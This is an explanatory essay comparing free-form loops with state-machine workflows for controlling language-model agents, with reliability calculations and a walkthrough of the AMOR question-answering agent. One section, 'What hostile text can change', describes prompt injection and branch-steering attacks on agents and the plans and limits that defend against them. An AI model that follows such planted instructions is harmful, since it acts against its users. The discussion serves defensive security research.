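# State machines and free-form loops for controlling language-model agents: reliability and the evidence from question answering

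## Two ways to control a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and lets the model's outputs trigger tools, such as a web search, a database query or a command on a computer. The model itself only produces text. In a tool call, that text names a tool and supplies its inputs, and the program runs the tool. The program then adds the result to the context, which is the text the model receives on a given call. The model retains nothing between calls, so it can use earlier findings only if they are in the context.

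Designers control language-model agents in two main ways. In a free-form loop, the model chooses the next action at every turn and decides when to stop. In a fixed workflow, code sets the order of the steps and the model does the work within them. The simplest fixed workflow is a straight pipeline. A state machine has a finite list of named states and an explicit rule for which state may follow which. It is more flexible than a pipeline because the rule can send the agent back a step or down another branch. The choice of design affects how reliable the agent is, what it costs to run, and how easily a person can find out what went wrong.

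### The free-form loop

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) sets out the standard example of a free-form loop. In each step, the model writes a thought, a line of free text about what it needs next, and then names an action, which is a tool call. The program runs the tool and adds the result, called the observation, to the context. The model then begins the next step with the whole history in its context.

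The context at step t is cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), the observations and actions so far. The model picks its next action from a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), a probability distribution over actions given that context. ReAct changes this setup only by widening the set of available actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language. A thought is an action from L. It joins the context and so affects every later choice, but it doesn't change the outside world or return an observation.

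For question answering, ReAct gave Google's PaLM-540B model three actions for using Wikipedia. "Search" returned the first five sentences of a named page, or five similar titles if no such page existed; "lookup" returned the next sentence on the page containing a given string; "finish" submitted an answer. The prompt included six handwritten sample runs to show the format. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions (those that need facts from two or more passages), ReAct's answer exactly matched the reference answer 27.4% of the time. The same model scored 25.7% when it acted without writing thoughts, and 29.4% when it reasoned from memory without tools. All three scores were far below the 67.5% that systems trained on the task reached in 2022.

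Current agents still use the loop, but without the special prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent works. Each model call returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call. After a tool request, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, so the context keeps growing until the program replaces it with a shorter version.

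A loop is free-form because the model chooses the path, but code usually sets some limits. The search agent in *MTA-Agent* (2026) stops when the model outputs a decision to stop with a stated confidence above 0.7. Regardless of the model's output, it also stops after two failed tool calls in a row, when the context gets too long, or after six iterations.

### The state machine

Finite-state machines are much older than language models. The usual example is a subway turnstile, which has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push through the gate locks it again. In general, a finite-state machine consists of a finite set of states S, a start state s₀, a set of final states F, an alphabet of inputs Σ, and a transition function δ: S × Σ → S, which gives the next state for each current state and input.

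The basic textbook state machine is an acceptor. It reads a string of symbols and outputs yes at the end if it stopped in a final state, or no if it did not. A transducer also produces outputs along the way. The entry *Automaton, finite* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics distinguishes Mealy automata, whose output depends on the state and the input, from Moore automata, whose output depends on the state alone. An agent has to act before it finishes, so a yes or no at the end is of little use. *StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore models its agent on the transducer.

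When the agent enters a state, the program runs that state's module, which is either a tool call or a model call with its own instructions. The module's output includes a branch token, a short label such as [RELEVANT]. The transition rule uses the current state and the token to determine the next state.

*AMOR* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an agent that answers questions from documents, defines the rule as μ: S × E → S, where E is the set of everything the modules can output. E is vast because a model can write almost any text, but the branch token reduces it to a few cases that fit in a table. StateFlow's rule instead uses the entire history, either by matching a string such as "Error" or by asking a model whether the problem is solved, and a counter caps the number of transitions. In both designs, "finite" describes only the control, since the agent also carries passages, sub-questions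 and partial answers that no short list of states could capture.

### One question under both designs

In an invented example, an agent must find the year the Tarn Head lighthouse began operating. It has a search tool that returns one passage at a time. A small state machine for this task could have three working states, two final states, and a limit of three passages.

| State | Result of its module | Branch token | Next state |
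|---|---|---|---|
| Search (start) | The tool returns a new passage | [FOUND] | Check |
| Search | No passage remains, or the agent has read three | [EMPTY] | Failed (final) |
| Check | The model judges that the passage answers the question | [RELEVANT] | Answer |
| Check | The model judges that it does not | [IRRELEVANT] | Search |
| Answer | The model writes an answer from the passage | [DONE] | Finished (final) |

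Suppose the first passage is about the Tarn Head ferry and the second has the date. The run goes Search, Check, Search, Check, Answer, and ends with "1871". It takes two searches and three model calls.

The designer can list every run that this table permits. The agent answers after reading one, two or three passages, or fails after reading none, one, two or three. The longest of these seven sequences has seven modules, and every sequence that reaches Answer passes through Check first.

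Now give a free-form loop the same search tool, a "finish" action and an instruction to check each passage before answering. One run might go like this:

| Turn | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the year the lighthouse began operating. | Search for "Tarn Head" | A passage about the Tarn Head ferry |
| 2 | This covers the ferry only. A narrower query should help. | Search for "Tarn Head lighthouse history" | A passage that dates the first lighting to 1871 |
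| 3 | The passage gives the year. | Finish with "1871" | None; the run ends |

The answer is the same, but at turn 2 the model rewrote the query in light of what had gone wrong. The machine can only fetch the next passage, so it fails if the date is not in the first three, unless the designer foresaw the problem and added a state for rewriting queries.

However, nothing forced the loop to check anything. The model could have answered from memory at turn 1, guessed a date from the ferry passage, or sent the same query repeatedly until it hit a cap. The instruction makes such runs less likely, whereas the transition table rules them out. But the table cannot ensure that the check is correct. If the model wrongly labels the ferry passage [RELEVANT], the machine goes straight to Answer.

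The two runs also differ in how much context the model gets. The Check module needs only the question and one passage, while the loop's model has the full history by turn 3. State machines make it easy to keep contexts narrow but do not require it. StateFlow, for example, passes the accumulated history from state to state.

### Who chooses the next step, and from how many options

A loop can be represented as a state machine. *Remember, Don't Re-read* (Jabbarvaziri, 2026) builds a ReAct agent for machine-learning experiments as a graph with three nodes. The Reason node calls the model. The Tools node runs any tool calls the model made and returns to Reason. The Check node determines whether to repeat the loop, without calling the model. This graph meets the definition of a state machine above, but it fixes very little in advance, because the model still chooses the tool, the inputs and the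 number of calls inside Reason.

So it is more informative to ask what chooses the next step, and from how many options, than to ask whether a system "is" a state machine. In the lighthouse machine's Check state, the model picks one of two labels, whereas in the loop it can search for any string or finish with any answer at every turn.

Chase (2023), in *OpenAI's Bet on a Cognitive Architecture*, makes a similar distinction. In a state machine, the model routes between steps but code lists the allowed transitions, while in an agent the model also determines the options. A second post, *What is a "cognitive architecture"?* (Chase, 2024), ranks designs by predictability. A developer knows all the steps of a chain beforehand, but not those of a router, which lets the model pick a branch. If a loop is added, the number of model calls could in theory be unlimited. By 2024, though, Chase had redefined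 "agent" to mean a system that also rewrites its own prompts, tools or code. Both posts draw on experience at LangChain, a company that builds frameworks for controlled designs, and neither reports an experiment.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools follow predefined code paths, from agents, in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The post recommends workflows for well-defined tasks where predictability matters, and agents for tasks where the number of steps can't be predicted, though agents cost more and their errors may compound.

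Anthropic uses "agent" only for the free-form loop and "agentic systems" for both kinds. In a note on Anthropic's post, Willison (2024) complains that most people who say "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition. The boundary between the two kinds is also blurry, because Anthropic counts one pattern as a workflow even though a central model decides on the subtasks and assigns them to other models, and so chooses much of what happens next.

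Real systems support treating this as a scale. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that 11 of them combined several control structures. Seven used a sequential ReAct loop as the main one. Rombaut did not test performance, so the study shows what designs exist and leaves open which work better. Four positions on the scale are enough for most purposes:

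| Design | Who chooses the next step | Options | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight pipeline | Code, before the run starts | One | Agentless, a coding agent of ten scripts in a row with no feedback between them |
| Branching machine | Code, after reading a module's output | A few listed transitions per state | The lighthouse machine |
| Machine with loops inside its states | Code between states, the model within them | Listed transitions outside, free tool use inside | Prometheus, a coding agent |
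| Open loop | The model, at every turn | Any tool with any input, or stopping | Codex |

Prometheus is an example of the third design. Within a state, the model runs a ReAct loop and picks its own tools. Code determines the next state, for instance by checking whether the agent has reproduced the bug.

Designs at the same position can differ in how much they let the model decide. In a memory-diagnosis example from *Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025), the code branches on whether a measured usage figure exceeds 0.9, without consulting the model. A program in the style of *LLM-as-Code* (2026) can ask the model "which stage next?" and branch on the reply. Both programs fix the permitted transitions, but the second can take the wrong path if the model misjudges which stage should come next.

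Automata have other uses in language-model software, including some that run over knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts). The use most easily confused with an agent's state machine is constrained decoding. A model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. In constrained decoding, an automaton can track the text so far and block any next token that would break a required format. This restricts what a model may write within a single call, while an agent's state machine restricts which call or tool comes next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) accordingly covers constrained decoding under text generation, separately from agent workflows. A designer can use both. For example, constrained decoding could force the Check module to emit one of its two labels, so that the transition rule always receives a valid label, though the model could still choose the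 wrong one.

### Controllability, error recovery and inspectability

Much of the argument for either design depends on these three properties, but researchers do not always mean the same thing by them.

Controllability is how far a designer can decide in advance which steps an agent takes and in what order. A tester can measure it without looking at the answers, by writing down a requirement, such as a check before every answer, running the agent on many tasks and counting the share of runs that comply. A second measure is the number of distinct sequences of steps the agent takes when it repeats one task. Barring bugs, the lighthouse machine complies every time by construction, so the first measure is mostly informative about loops. Yao and colleagues call ReAct controllable in another sense, because a person can redirect it mid-run by editing one of its thoughts. This is useful, but it gives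 no assurance about what the agent will do unattended.

Error recovery is an agent's ability to detect a failed step and then either reach a correct result or report the failure. The definition includes reported failures because a user is better off learning that a search found nothing than receiving an invented date. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) proposes a similar stopping rule for coding loops, in which every run ends in a named state (success, no-op, blocked, stalled or exhausted) and an error is never reported as success.

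An experimenter could measure recovery by introducing a known fault, such as an empty search result, into otherwise identical runs and counting how many end in a correct answer, a reported failure or an unflagged mistake. We learn less from sorting failures afterwards, as Yao and colleagues did by hand for a random sample of ReAct's wrong answers on HotpotQA. They attributed 47% to reasoning errors, including runs stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions, and 23% to searches that returned nothing useful. The loop often failed to recover, but these figures are not a recovery rate, because the labels for successful runs don't show how many had recovered from a bad search.

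Inspectability is how easily a person can find which step of a run went wrong and correct it. Measuring it properly means giving people recorded runs with a known faulty step, recording how many find it and how long they take, then applying their correction and running the agent again. Arguments for inspectability are usually based on features of the design instead, and the features differ from paper to paper. Guan and colleagues argue that separate modules let users diagnose mistakes easily. Rombaut calls graph-based control flow inspectable because the framework can save it and set checkpoints in it. Yao and colleagues say the advantage of ReAct is that people can read its thoughts.

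There is some reason to doubt that last argument. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) examined ReAct on sequential decision tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game set in a household. It attributed the method's performance to the similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the task, not to the interleaving of thoughts with actions or the specific content of the guidance. If the thoughts did little to produce the behaviour, reading them may not reveal the source of a mistake. The result might not apply to newer loops, which may depend less on worked examples. Still, a readable trace is weak evidence of inspectability until someone has used it to find a fault and shown that the correction works.

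## What can be derived from the design alone

A designer can answer some questions about a state machine without running a model. The transition table fixes which orders of steps can occur and, with a counter, how long a run can last. These limits are close to certain. We can also estimate accuracy by assuming a few probabilities, but those estimates are much less certain, mainly because they tend to treat repeated tries as independent, and the data contradict that.

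### Which orders of steps can occur

To verify that the lighthouse agent never answers without a passed check, we can delete the [RELEVANT] transition from Check to Answer and search the rest of the graph from the start state. The search reaches Check and Failed but never Answer, so any run that ends in an answer must have used the deleted transition. This holds for any model because the result doesn't depend on which label the model picks.

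Model checking is a general technique in which a program examines every path through a formal description of a system. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) explains that such a description can represent the language model as a "non-deterministic oracle", a component that might return anything.

In *Agentproof*, Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026) automated these searches for four agent frameworks. Their tool extracts the graph from the developer's code, removes the human-approval steps, and looks for a path that still reaches a sensitive tool. It also looks for dead ends and for cycles with no way out, and prints any offending path it finds. In one example, a developer adds a drafting step for normal-priority email but forgets to connect it to the sending step, so those emails are never sent. Ordinary testing would catch this only if someone tested a normal-priority email. The tool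 found structural defects in 5 of 18 workflows, but the researchers wrote the workflows themselves and included known mistakes, so the figure doesn't measure how common such defects are.

A designer can easily verify the wrong requirement. Suppose the designer inserts a Fetch state between Check and Answer to pull in the rest of the article. Every path to Answer still goes through Check, so the workflow passes the deletion test, but the model now answers partly from unchecked text. The designer wants a check after the most recent retrieval. To verify this, the search must track both the current state and whether the agent holds unchecked text. In general, a rule with |Q| states of its own and a graph with |V| states give at most |V| × |Q| combinations to search, which is a very small number for real workflows. Xavier and colleagues used this method to find a missing review step that had not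 shown up in ten random runs of the same workflow.

The search is uninformative for a free-form loop because the graph allows tool calls in any order. But a designer could program the "finish" action to reject any call made before a check has passed. The loop would then satisfy this one requirement as surely as the lighthouse machine does. The guarantee comes from the rules that the code enforces, and a state machine is one convenient way to enforce many of them at once.

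Conclusions drawn from the graph hold only if it matches the program that actually runs. Agentproof recognises human-approval steps in one framework by looking for "human" in the step's name, which is brittle, and some frameworks let an agent change its own graph during a run.

The bigger caveat is that the guarantee covers only the order of steps, not their content. The model can still label the ferry passage [RELEVANT], and no search of the graph can rule that out because the text the model reads is unbounded. *Lean4Agent* (2026) goes further by attaching conditions that must hold before each step and conditions that should hold after it, then proving that these fit together across the workflow. But the proof assumes that each model call does its job correctly, which is usually what is in doubt.

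### What hostile text can change

The text an agent reads may include instructions that someone planted to manipulate it, which is called prompt injection. In a free-form loop, a successful injection can in principle trigger any tool the agent has. A fixed workflow is safer in one respect, because planted text can influence which branch token a module emits but can't add a transition to the table.

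*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that must email today's schedule to the user's boss. The assistant commits to two tool calls, reading the calendar and sending the email, before it sees any calendar entry. A malicious entry then cannot cause a third call or change the recipient, but it can still alter the body of the email.

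In the lighthouse machine, the Check module could label a planted passage with a false date [RELEVANT], and the agent would report the false date. The passage could not make the agent send an email, because no state sends email. It also could not affect the verdict on any other passage if the Check module sees one passage at a time. This second protection depends on the narrow context, so a state machine that passes its full history from state to state would lose it.

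Security researchers distinguish control-flow integrity from data-flow integrity. Control-flow integrity means that every action belongs to a plan fixed in advance. Data-flow integrity means that untrusted text cannot determine which permitted branch the agent takes or what values its important actions receive. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that operate a computer through its screen, following a branching plan written before they see anything on it. The design achieved control-flow integrity, but the paper shows that misleading page content could still send the agent down a harmful branch of its own plan, an attack it calls branch steering.

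Branch steering seems to succeed very often when there is no other defense. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested it on a purpose-built benchmark in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*. Attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a ReAct agent and 89.5% of the time against an agent with a plan fixed in advance, so the fixed plan alone added very little protection here. Part of the reason is that a plan that specifies only a "click" guarantees little, since the same click can open a harmless tab or confirm a wire transfer. A graph whose steps are specific tool calls constrains the agent much more.

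Zingrillo and colleagues then added limits, also fixed in advance, on which sites, tools and values each branch could use. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against this version, and it kept 97% of the plain planner's performance on clean tasks. The benchmark counts an attack as successful when the harmful action breaks one of the active limits, so this result shows that the enforcement works, but not that the limits would suit every deployment.

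### How long a run can last

The lighthouse machine can return from Check to Search, so its table contains a cycle. Only the limit of three passages guarantees that the cycle ends. Without that limit, a model that kept outputting [IRRELEVANT] would keep the agent running for as long as the search tool had passages to return. Agentproof's test for inescapable cycles would not flag this cycle, because it has an exit, even if the run never takes it. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) presents a program that scans agents' code for feedback paths that can repeat costly or state-changing actions without an effective limit.

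With a limit of n passages, the longest run has 2n + 1 modules, or seven when n = 3. It consists of n searches, a check after each, and then either an answer or a final search that finds nothing.

When one cycle contains another, the maximum run length grows with the product of their limits. Suppose the designer adds a Rewrite state, which the original example lacked. When a query's passages run out, the model writes a new query and the passage count starts again, up to r times. The longest run is now (r + 1)(2n + 1) + r modules. With three passages per query and two rewrites, that is 23 modules, of which at most 12 are model calls. The designer can therefore cap the cost of a question, provided each call also has a length limit. Without a limit on rewrites, the passage limit would not bound the run, because every rewrite resets the passage count.

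A cap on turns also guarantees that a free-form loop ends, so termination is a weak argument for state machines. The calculation is more useful for showing how a state machine divides its budget between searching, checking and rewriting, which the model decides when there is only a cap on turns.

### Steps in series and steps with a checker

Suppose a task takes n steps, each step is right with probability ρ, the steps fail independently, and one wrong step ruins the result. The task then succeeds with probability ρⁿ. With ten steps and ρ = 0.95, that probability is about 0.60. Raising it to 0.95 would require each step to be right about 99.5% of the time. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Toward Reliable Design of LLM-Enabled Agentic Workflows*, give the general form, in which the reliability of a sequence is the product of its steps' reliabilities. They explicitly assume independence.

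This seems to count against dividing a task into modules. If a single model call succeeds 70% of the time, a five-step version needs a success rate above 93% at every step to match it. Narrower instructions might achieve that, but the formula can't be used to determine whether they do. The formula also applies to loops, since they take steps in sequence too, but it underestimates the reliability of any agent that can notice an earlier mistake and go back.

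A designer can improve on the plain product by adding a checker (a rule, tool or model call that accepts or rejects a step's output) and retrying after each rejection. Let p be the probability that a step's output is right, a the probability that the checker accepts a right output, and b the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Each try then ends in one of three ways:

- The output is right and the checker accepts it, with probability pa.
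- The output is wrong and the checker accepts it, with probability (1 − p)b.
- The checker rejects the output, and the agent tries again.

If the agent can retry without limit, the accepted output is right with probability

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose a step's output is correct with probability p = 0.8, and a checker accepts correct outputs with probability a = 0.95. If a strict checker accepts wrong outputs with probability b = 0.2, an accepted output is correct with probability 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.04) = 0.95. With a lenient checker, for which b = 0.9, that probability is 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.18), or about 0.81, barely better than with no checker. Over ten such steps in series, the probability of success is about 11% with no checker, 12% with the lenient one and 60% with the strict one.

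The odds of a right result start at p/(1 − p), and checking with unlimited retries multiplies them by a/b. So a checker helps only if a exceeds b, and one that approves nearly everything is close to useless even though it almost never rejects right results.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a version of this result for a limited number of tries. With N tries, the result above is multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, where s = pa + (1 − p)b is the probability that the checker accepts a try. More tries bring the agent closer to the ceiling but cannot take it past.

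When the agent gets only one try, a checker lowers the share of right answers because it rejects some good outputs. In the strict example, the share falls from 80% to 76%. Iyengar found the same pattern in data from coding agents, where filtering single attempts through a model-based checker cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. The checker may still be worth using, because in the strict example it reduces unflagged mistakes from 20% of runs to 4%, and the rest become reported failures.

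Real checkers can accept many wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Iyengar calculated that a randomly chosen judge from a pool of eight language models accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. With p = 0.8, those rates would give a ceiling of 88%. A majority vote of nine judge calls left the ceiling at about 88%, because acceptance of right and wrong answers rose together. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, extra judge calls helped. A designer therefore needs to measure a and b on the task at hand rather than assume that more checking is better.

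### Why retries disappoint

The retry formula treats each try as independent, with the same chance of success. Suppose instead that the model gets the same four-fifths of tasks right on every try and the rest wrong on every try. Its average accuracy is still 0.8, but retrying the tasks it gets wrong only gives the checker more chances to accept a wrong answer.

The table compares the cases for a = 0.95. Each cell gives the percentages of runs that end in a right answer, an unflagged mistake and a reported failure, in that order.

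| Tries allowed | Independent tries, strict checker (b = 0.2) | Independent tries, lenient checker (b = 0.9) | One task in five hopeless, strict checker (b = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 / 4 / 20 | 76 / 18 / 6 | 76 / 4 / 20 |
| 3 | 94 / 5 / 1 | 81 / 19 / 0 | 80 / 10 / 10 |
| No limit | 95 / 5 / 0 | 81 / 19 / 0 | 80 / 20 / 0 |

In the last column, removing the three-try limit gains essentially nothing and turns every reported failure into a mistake. This is a reason to cap retries even when they add no time or expense.

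Real models fall between the independent and hopeless cases. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) modelled tasks as a mixture of easy and hard ones, and later data support the idea. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would include a right answer 96% of the time. Iyengar used the measured success rate for each problem and got 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

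A more direct test comes from *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), which had an agent fix real bugs in Python programs. The first attempt passed in 268 of 449 cases, about 60%. If attempts were independent, a plain retry should have fixed about 60% of the failures too, but it fixed 29.8%.

Retries may succeed less often than independence predicts because tasks differ in difficulty, or because a failed attempt stays in the context and misleads the language model. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) models the second effect and applies the result to a coding agent that solved 76.1% of tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts were independent, the agent would have solved 98.6% within three. Yang's model matches the 81.2% almost exactly, but this is weak support because Yang fitted the model's free parameter to that number. Two other agents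 in the paper started each attempt afresh and fell even further short of the independent prediction. One went from 33.2% to 49.5% over five attempts, where independence predicts 86.7%. Yang attributes those gaps to task difficulty, which could explain much of the first agent's gap too.

A failed attempt left in the context can also do harm, at least for very small models. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. When the models chose among four actions, the probability of choosing the one that had just failed rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the program recorded the call and its error message. Most of the increase came from the presence of the call's text, regardless of what the error message contained. Clearing the context before a retry, as Yang recommends, produced the most repetition of any method in Gumaan's tests,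 because a model that always picks its most likely output repeats itself when the context is identical. Larger models may behave differently, but a transition that sends a rejected step back to the same module with the same input is probably a worse design than one that changes the input first.

The checker's errors are not independent either. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, found that models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, even when they weren't told which model had written each answer. So b is probably higher when the same model writes and checks. Using a different model as the checker may only partly fix this. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

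Finally, a correct rejection helps only if the agent can then produce a better answer. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten models working as command-line agents. They almost always checked their work, but when a check exposed an error, they repaired it only 49% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 24% to 76% across models.

### A million steps without an error

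The most impressive case for fixed decomposition comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move counts as failure.

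Their system, MAKER, made every move a separate subtask. Each prompt gave the model (GPT-4.1 mini, which is small and cheap) the overall strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and requested the next move and the resulting position. The program sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It also discarded answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, on the theory that these are signs of faulty reasoning. The system completed all the moves without an error.

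The arithmetic explains why voting matters so much. If a wrong answer has only one form, and the model gives the right answer with probability p, requiring a lead of k votes makes a step right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The chance of a perfect run is the chance that a step is correct, raised to the power of the number of steps. If p = 0.999, roughly the rate for the shorter answers in this experiment, one call per move gives effectively no chance of a perfect run. Requiring a lead of two votes raises the chance to about 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

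So a series of steps can still succeed if code can correct each one before the next begins. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers supplied the strategy and defined the steps. Every step was the same kind of problem, and all the model needed to know about earlier steps was in a short description of the disks. A short conventional program can also solve the puzzle, as the researchers acknowledge, but they wanted to test whether models can execute long tasks.

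Most importantly, the errors were close to independent, which voting depends on. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times. If the model gets some step right only 40% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead lowers that to about 23%, and one such step is enough to make the whole run fail.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like that in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, where the player swaps two rows of pieces by sliding and jumping. Most moves had almost no errors, but on a few the models were wrong more than half the time, and voting could not fix them. With one move per call, OpenAI's o4-mini failed on puzzles with more than 11 pieces a side (11 a side takes just 143 moves). Restoring some of the context around the isolated steps helped. The model reached 13 a side when, at points of disagreement, it predicted eight moves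 ahead and the program combined overlapping predictions.

Answering questions from documents looks more like the second puzzle, or worse. The number of steps is often unknown at the start, some passages are much harder to judge than others, and correct answers may be worded differently, which makes votes hard to count. Meyerson and colleagues list unknown numbers of steps and inexact matches among the problems their framework has yet to handle.

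### Tasks the graph does not cover

All the calculations so far assume that a correct path exists. Let coverage, c, be the share of tasks for which the designer's state machine contains one, and let r be the machine's success rate on those tasks. If it fails on everything else, its overall success rate is cr. It beats a free-form loop with overall success rate q only when

cr > q.

With c = 0.9 and r = 0.85, the machine succeeds on 76.5% of all tasks. A loop that succeeds on 80% would do better overall, even though the machine succeeds on 85% of the tasks it was built for. At the same coverage, the machine would need r above about 0.89 to beat this loop.

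The loop's success rate can be split between tasks the machine covers and tasks it does not. Say the uncovered tasks are a tenth of all tasks and the loop succeeds on half of them. The loop then gains five percentage points from them, so the machine has to be about 5.6 points better on the covered tasks to match the loop overall. If the machine could detect uncovered tasks and hand them to the loop, the combined system would succeed on 76.5% + 5% = 81.5% of all tasks. This is an upper limit, since detection can fail.

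The designer can also add branches to raise c, but every extra branch is another choice the model can get wrong. Suppose new branches raise c from 0.9 to 0.95 and require one additional routing decision. The change improves overall reliability only if the model makes that decision correctly more than about 94.7% of the time.

Coverage depends on which tasks users bring, so it has to be measured, whereas the order of steps can be read off the graph. The screen-operating agents of Foerster and colleagues give some idea of how much a plan may need to cover. Their plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on a benchmark with well-defined tools, and roughly half of the steps in a plan were fallbacks that did not run on a given attempt. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. That loss reflects both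 missing branches and mistakes on existing ones, so it does not give c on its own. A designer who writes one graph for all tasks has to anticipate more than the model in this study, which wrote a new plan for every task.

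## A state machine that answers questions from documents

AMOR, whose transition rule appeared above, is one of the earliest state machines for knowledge-grounded question answering, in which an agent answers from retrieved documents rather than from the model's memory alone. Guan and colleagues presented it in 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and compared it with ReAct on three sets of questions. They used Llama-2-7B (a small open model from Meta), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all now long outdated. The absolute scores therefore matter little today, but the differences between designs run on the same model are still informative.

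### The seven states

Formally, AMOR is a quadruple {S, M, E, μ}. S is a list of states with one start state and one final state, M is a list of modules with one for each state, E is the set of outputs, and μ is the transition function. AMOR produces the symbols that drive it, rather than receiving them from outside as a textbook state machine does.

The program gives each module only the variables the designers listed for it, such as the question or the sub-queries answered so far. It adds each output to a log, and the run ends when the final module returns an answer.

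For questions about a collection of documents, the machine has seven states. Four call the model and three call a search tool.

| State | What its module receives | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decompose (model, start) | The question; earlier sub-queries and their answers | [NEXT] and a new sub-query | SearchDoc |
| | | [FINISH] | Complete |
| SearchDoc (tool) | The sub-query | An extract from the best-matching document | Judge |
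| Judge (model) | The question; earlier sub-queries and answers; the current sub-query; the extract | [RELEVANT] | SearchPsg |
| | | [IRRELEVANT] | NextDoc |
| NextDoc (tool) | Nothing new | An extract from the next document | Judge |
| | | No document left | Decompose |
| SearchPsg (tool) | The sub-query; the chosen document | Three passages from that document | Answer |
| Answer (model) | The question; earlier sub-queries and answers; the current sub-query; the passages | [ANSWERABLE], an answer and the passage that supports it | Decompose |
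| | | [UNANSWERABLE] | NextDoc |
| Complete (model, final) | The question; the evidence passages | The final answer | None; the run ends |

The tools use Contriever, a retrieval model that ranks passages by how well they match a query. SearchDoc ranks passages from the whole collection, keeps the best one from each document and returns the top result. NextDoc returns up to nine of the others, one at a time. SearchPsg ranks the passages within a single document. The agent therefore judges a document from a short extract before reading more of it.

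### One question through the machine

One worked example in AMOR's prompts uses a HotpotQA question about whether *Arthur's Magazine* or *First for Women* started first. A run on this question could go as follows.

Decompose starts with an empty history and outputs [NEXT] with a sub-query such as "When did Arthur's Magazine start?" SearchDoc returns an extract from the magazine's Wikipedia article, and Judge labels it [RELEVANT]. SearchPsg fetches three passages from the article. Answer reads them and outputs [ANSWERABLE], the year 1844 and the number of the passage that contains it. The program stores the year with its sub-query and keeps the passage as evidence.

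The agent returns to Decompose, where the model generates a question about when *First for Women* started. Suppose SearchDoc returns an extract about another women's magazine. Judge outputs [IRRELEVANT], and NextDoc fetches the second-ranked document, which is the right one. The agent goes through Judge, SearchPsg and Answer again and finds the year 1989. If the three passages had lacked the date, Answer would have output [UNANSWERABLE] and the agent would have moved on to another document.

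Decompose would normally then run a third time and output [FINISH], but the experiments allowed at most two sub-queries on HotpotQA, so the program went straight to Complete after the second. Complete reads the question and the two stored passages and answers "Arthur's Magazine". The run goes through 13 modules, eight of which call the model.

Complete receives only the passages, not the years 1844 and 1989, so it has to find the dates again. The final answer can therefore be correct even if Answer extracts the wrong date from the right passage.

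### The longest run, and the missing way to decline

The longest run occurs when every document looks relevant but none contains the answer. For each sub-query, Decompose and SearchDoc run once. Each of the ten documents then goes through Judge, SearchPsg and Answer, followed by NextDoc, which finds no documents left after the tenth. That makes 2 + 10 × 4 = 42 module executions, of which 1 + 10 × 2 = 21 call the model. A run with two such sub-queries and a final Complete executes 85 modules and makes 43 model calls. With k sub-queries and n documents for each, a run executes at most k(4n + 2) + 1 modules and makes at most k(2n + 1) + 1 model calls.

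Typical runs were much shorter. With GPT-4, AMOR averaged 19.3 steps per HotpotQA question. A run takes 11 modules if Judge accepts the first document for both sub-queries, and each rejected document adds two, so the agent probably rejected several documents per question.

When the documents for a sub-query run out, the program records "No Answer" beside that sub-query and returns to Decompose. It also adds the first extract it found to the evidence, even though Judge or Answer has already rejected that document. Decompose's input includes the "No Answer" entry, so it can try a different sub-query if the limit allows one. Complete receives only the question and the evidence, so it has to answer from the rejected passage without any indication that it was rejected.

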